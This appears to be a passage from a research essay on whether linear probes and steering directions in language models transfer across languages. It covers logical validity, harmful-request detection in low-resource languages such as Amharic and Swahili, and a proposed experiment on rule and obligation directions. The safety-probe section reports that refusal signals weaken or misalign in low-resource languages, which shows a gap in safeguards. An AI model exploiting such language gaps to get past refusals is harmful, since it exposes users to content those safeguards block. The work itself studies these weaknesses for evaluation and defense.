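Accuracy improved in every model, but the result depends on both the probe and the steering. When Mistral's probe chose the right class, the steered model answered correctly nearly 100% of the time in all languages. Maraia and colleagues conclude that Mistral has a consistent direction for validity across languages and that the English probe limited accuracy.

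The near-perfect steering has a simpler explanation. The researchers calculated C from arguments that the model had judged correctly, so the average for valid arguments probably also reflects the answer "valid". Moving the hidden state far enough towards that average could make the model answer "valid" whatever the argument. At α = 1, the formula replaces h with C, so that hidden state keeps nothing specific to the argument. The probe's transfer is therefore better evidence about validity than the steering's transfer.

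The probe could also have used a shortcut. Every argument follows one of 24 logical schemes, and translation preserves the meaning of words such as "all", "no" and "some". Unless the test uses new schemes, a probe could pass by learning which combinations of these words occur in valid arguments, without representing validity in general.

Steering raised Mistral's accuracy in the other languages from 60% to 72%, but the ratio of accuracy to the influence of plausibility fell from 5.45 to 3.89, so plausibility probably influenced the steered answers more than the original ones. A test of rules across languages should report the effect of "must" separately from accuracy, because a probe could become both more accurate and more dependent on that word.

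### Safety probes in low-resource languages

The closest evidence for a normative label comes from research on harmful requests. Whether a model should help with a request depends on standards of conduct, but harmfulness isn't the same as breaking a stated rule.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained a probe on English requests and tested it in nine other languages. In the easy test, the harmful requests and the harmless instructions came from unrelated collections. The hard test used XSTest, in which harmless requests are worded like harmful ones. (One passage of the paper calls XSTest's harmful requests safe, apparently by mistake.) The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. Translation quality is a score out of 100 for how similar the English text is to the original after being translated into the other language and back.

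| Language | Translation quality | AUROC, easy test | AUROC, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.8 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Mandarin | 62.4 | 0.999 | 0.964 |
| Arabic | 67.7 | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Hindi | 72.0 | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 68.6 | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 61.9 | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 55.5 | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The direction seems to work in every language on the easy test. On the hard test, it still works well in French and Mandarin, but its accuracy in Amharic is close to chance. Results for Aya-Expanse-8B were similar. An earlier study, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), examined 23 languages and concluded that models still represent harm in languages where they often fail to refuse. According to Balani and Panda, that study used easy comparison texts, which can't distinguish an intact signal from a weak one.

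Poor translation doesn't fully explain the collapse. Mandarin and Swahili have almost the same translation quality, yet the drop from the easy to the hard test was 0.035 in Mandarin and 0.204 in Swahili. But mistranslating the one word that makes a request harmless can change the correct label while barely lowering a general quality score. Similarly, replacing "must" with "may" in a rule would turn a requirement into a permission with little effect on the score.

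The choice of layer could also contribute to the drop. For each test, Balani and Panda chose the layer that worked best in English, layer 13 of 28 for the easy test and layer 23 for the hard one. Directions from later layers may be more specific to a language. Comparing both tests at every layer would show how much the choice of layer matters. The two tests also use different harmful requests, so the drop doesn't come only from changing the harmless ones.

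The drop may also come from how a model divides text into tokens. For each word of the English text, Qwen needs about eight tokens in the Telugu translation but only about one in the Mandarin. After the researchers controlled for this and for translation quality, the link between a language's resources and the drop was no longer significant. Nine languages are too few to tell which factor is responsible.

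Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, compared the directions themselves. They examined Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, with native speakers correcting the translations and writing culturally adapted versions. For each language, they subtracted the average hidden state of safe requests from that of harmful ones, and measured how much of the English direction remained:

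retained share = (d_English · d_other) / (d_English · d_English)

At layer 16 of Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, the retained share was below 10% in all cases except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. The Swahili direction in Llama had a cosine of 0.46 with the English one, and its retained share was lower partly because it was only about 59% as long. In the other cases, the cosines were between −0.15 and 0.14, so the directions had little in common.

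Oppong and colleagues also found cosines of at least 0.95 between the directions from the literal and adapted versions within each language. They suggest that the models encode the harmful content but don't connect it to their safety mechanisms. The high cosines are weak evidence for this, because both directions are computed by subtracting the same set of safe requests, and any peculiarity of that set makes the directions more alike.

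The study also has no comparison language in which transfer should succeed, and the models often wrote poor text in the four languages, so a low retained share could mean that the model barely understood the requests. Another weakness is that the study compares the directions at only one layer. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that the refusal directions in Bashkir and Tajik did align with the English one, but at different layers.

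### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have trained a probe for obligation, permission or norm violation in one language and tested it in another while controlling for wording. The conditional rules about dogs and cats worked in six languages, but they determined which word to output, not how anyone should behave. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists transferring moral steering vectors between languages as future work.

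In each language, the experiment would independently vary whether the rule is still in force and how it is worded. It could build on the earlier texts about a club that kept only one of its rules about shoes and hats. The sign would read "You must take your shoes off" in half the texts and "Shoes off inside" in the other half.

German, Chinese and Turkish would be useful to test alongside English. German has a close relative of "must" that also expresses guesses. Chinese has a different script and usually uses different words for duties and guesses, while Turkish can express obligation with a suffix. Native speakers should write the texts instead of translating the English ones, and other native readers should confirm which rules apply. Using language models to label the texts would be risky, because Park and colleagues found that adding an obligation verb strongly changes how models label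 sentences.

The researcher would first train a probe within each language and check that it works on new texts. If the English probe failed, she would have no direction to test in another language. This is a real possibility, because most detectors also failed on the crossed legal cases, which required combining two pieces of information. In that case, she could use simpler texts, such as "Shoes off inside" and "You must try the cake."

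Next, she would train a probe on ordinary English texts, where rules and "must" usually occur together. She would then measure the effects of the rule and of the wording in each language, as in the earlier factorial design. The table gives the predictions for the simplest cases.

| What the English direction tracks | Effect of wording in English | Effect of the rule in Chinese | Effect of wording in Chinese |
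|---|---|---|---|
| The token "must" | Large | None | None |
| The meaning of "must" | Large | None | Large |
| The rule, in a form common to both languages | None | Large | None |
| The rule, in a form specific to English | None | None | None |

A real direction would probably mix these. To compare languages, she should divide both effects in each language by the spread of scores in that language. If the wording affected scores in Chinese, that would mean the confound had transferred along with the direction, even if the overall AUROC was high.

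A second probe, trained on the crossed English texts, would show whether the model has a direction for rules that also works in Chinese. The ordinary probe shows only what direction a typical dataset produces. If only the second probe worked in Chinese, the problem would be the usual training data, not the model.

She could choose the layer using German texts and then test the rule direction in Chinese and Turkish, reporting the other layers too in case the signal appears at a different depth. She would also train a second direction to detect only obligation words. If it ranked the Chinese rules as accurately as the rule direction did, the test would give no evidence that the rule direction represents more than word meaning.

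Finally, she could add the English rule direction while the model judges, in Chinese, whether a member who keeps his shoes on has broken a rule. The controls would be random directions, the obligation-word direction, and the direction from acceptable to unacceptable conduct. The last is needed because a general shift towards condemnation could also make the model answer "yes".

A smaller test of this kind could use existing material. Liga and colleagues found that adding the difference between moral phrases and phrases about other norms raised the probability of words for morality after "is a matter of" by 6 to 39 percentage points. Their prompts and answers were in English. If the same direction also raised the probability of the Chinese words for morality, it would represent more than a preference for particular English tokens, though it could still represent only their meaning.
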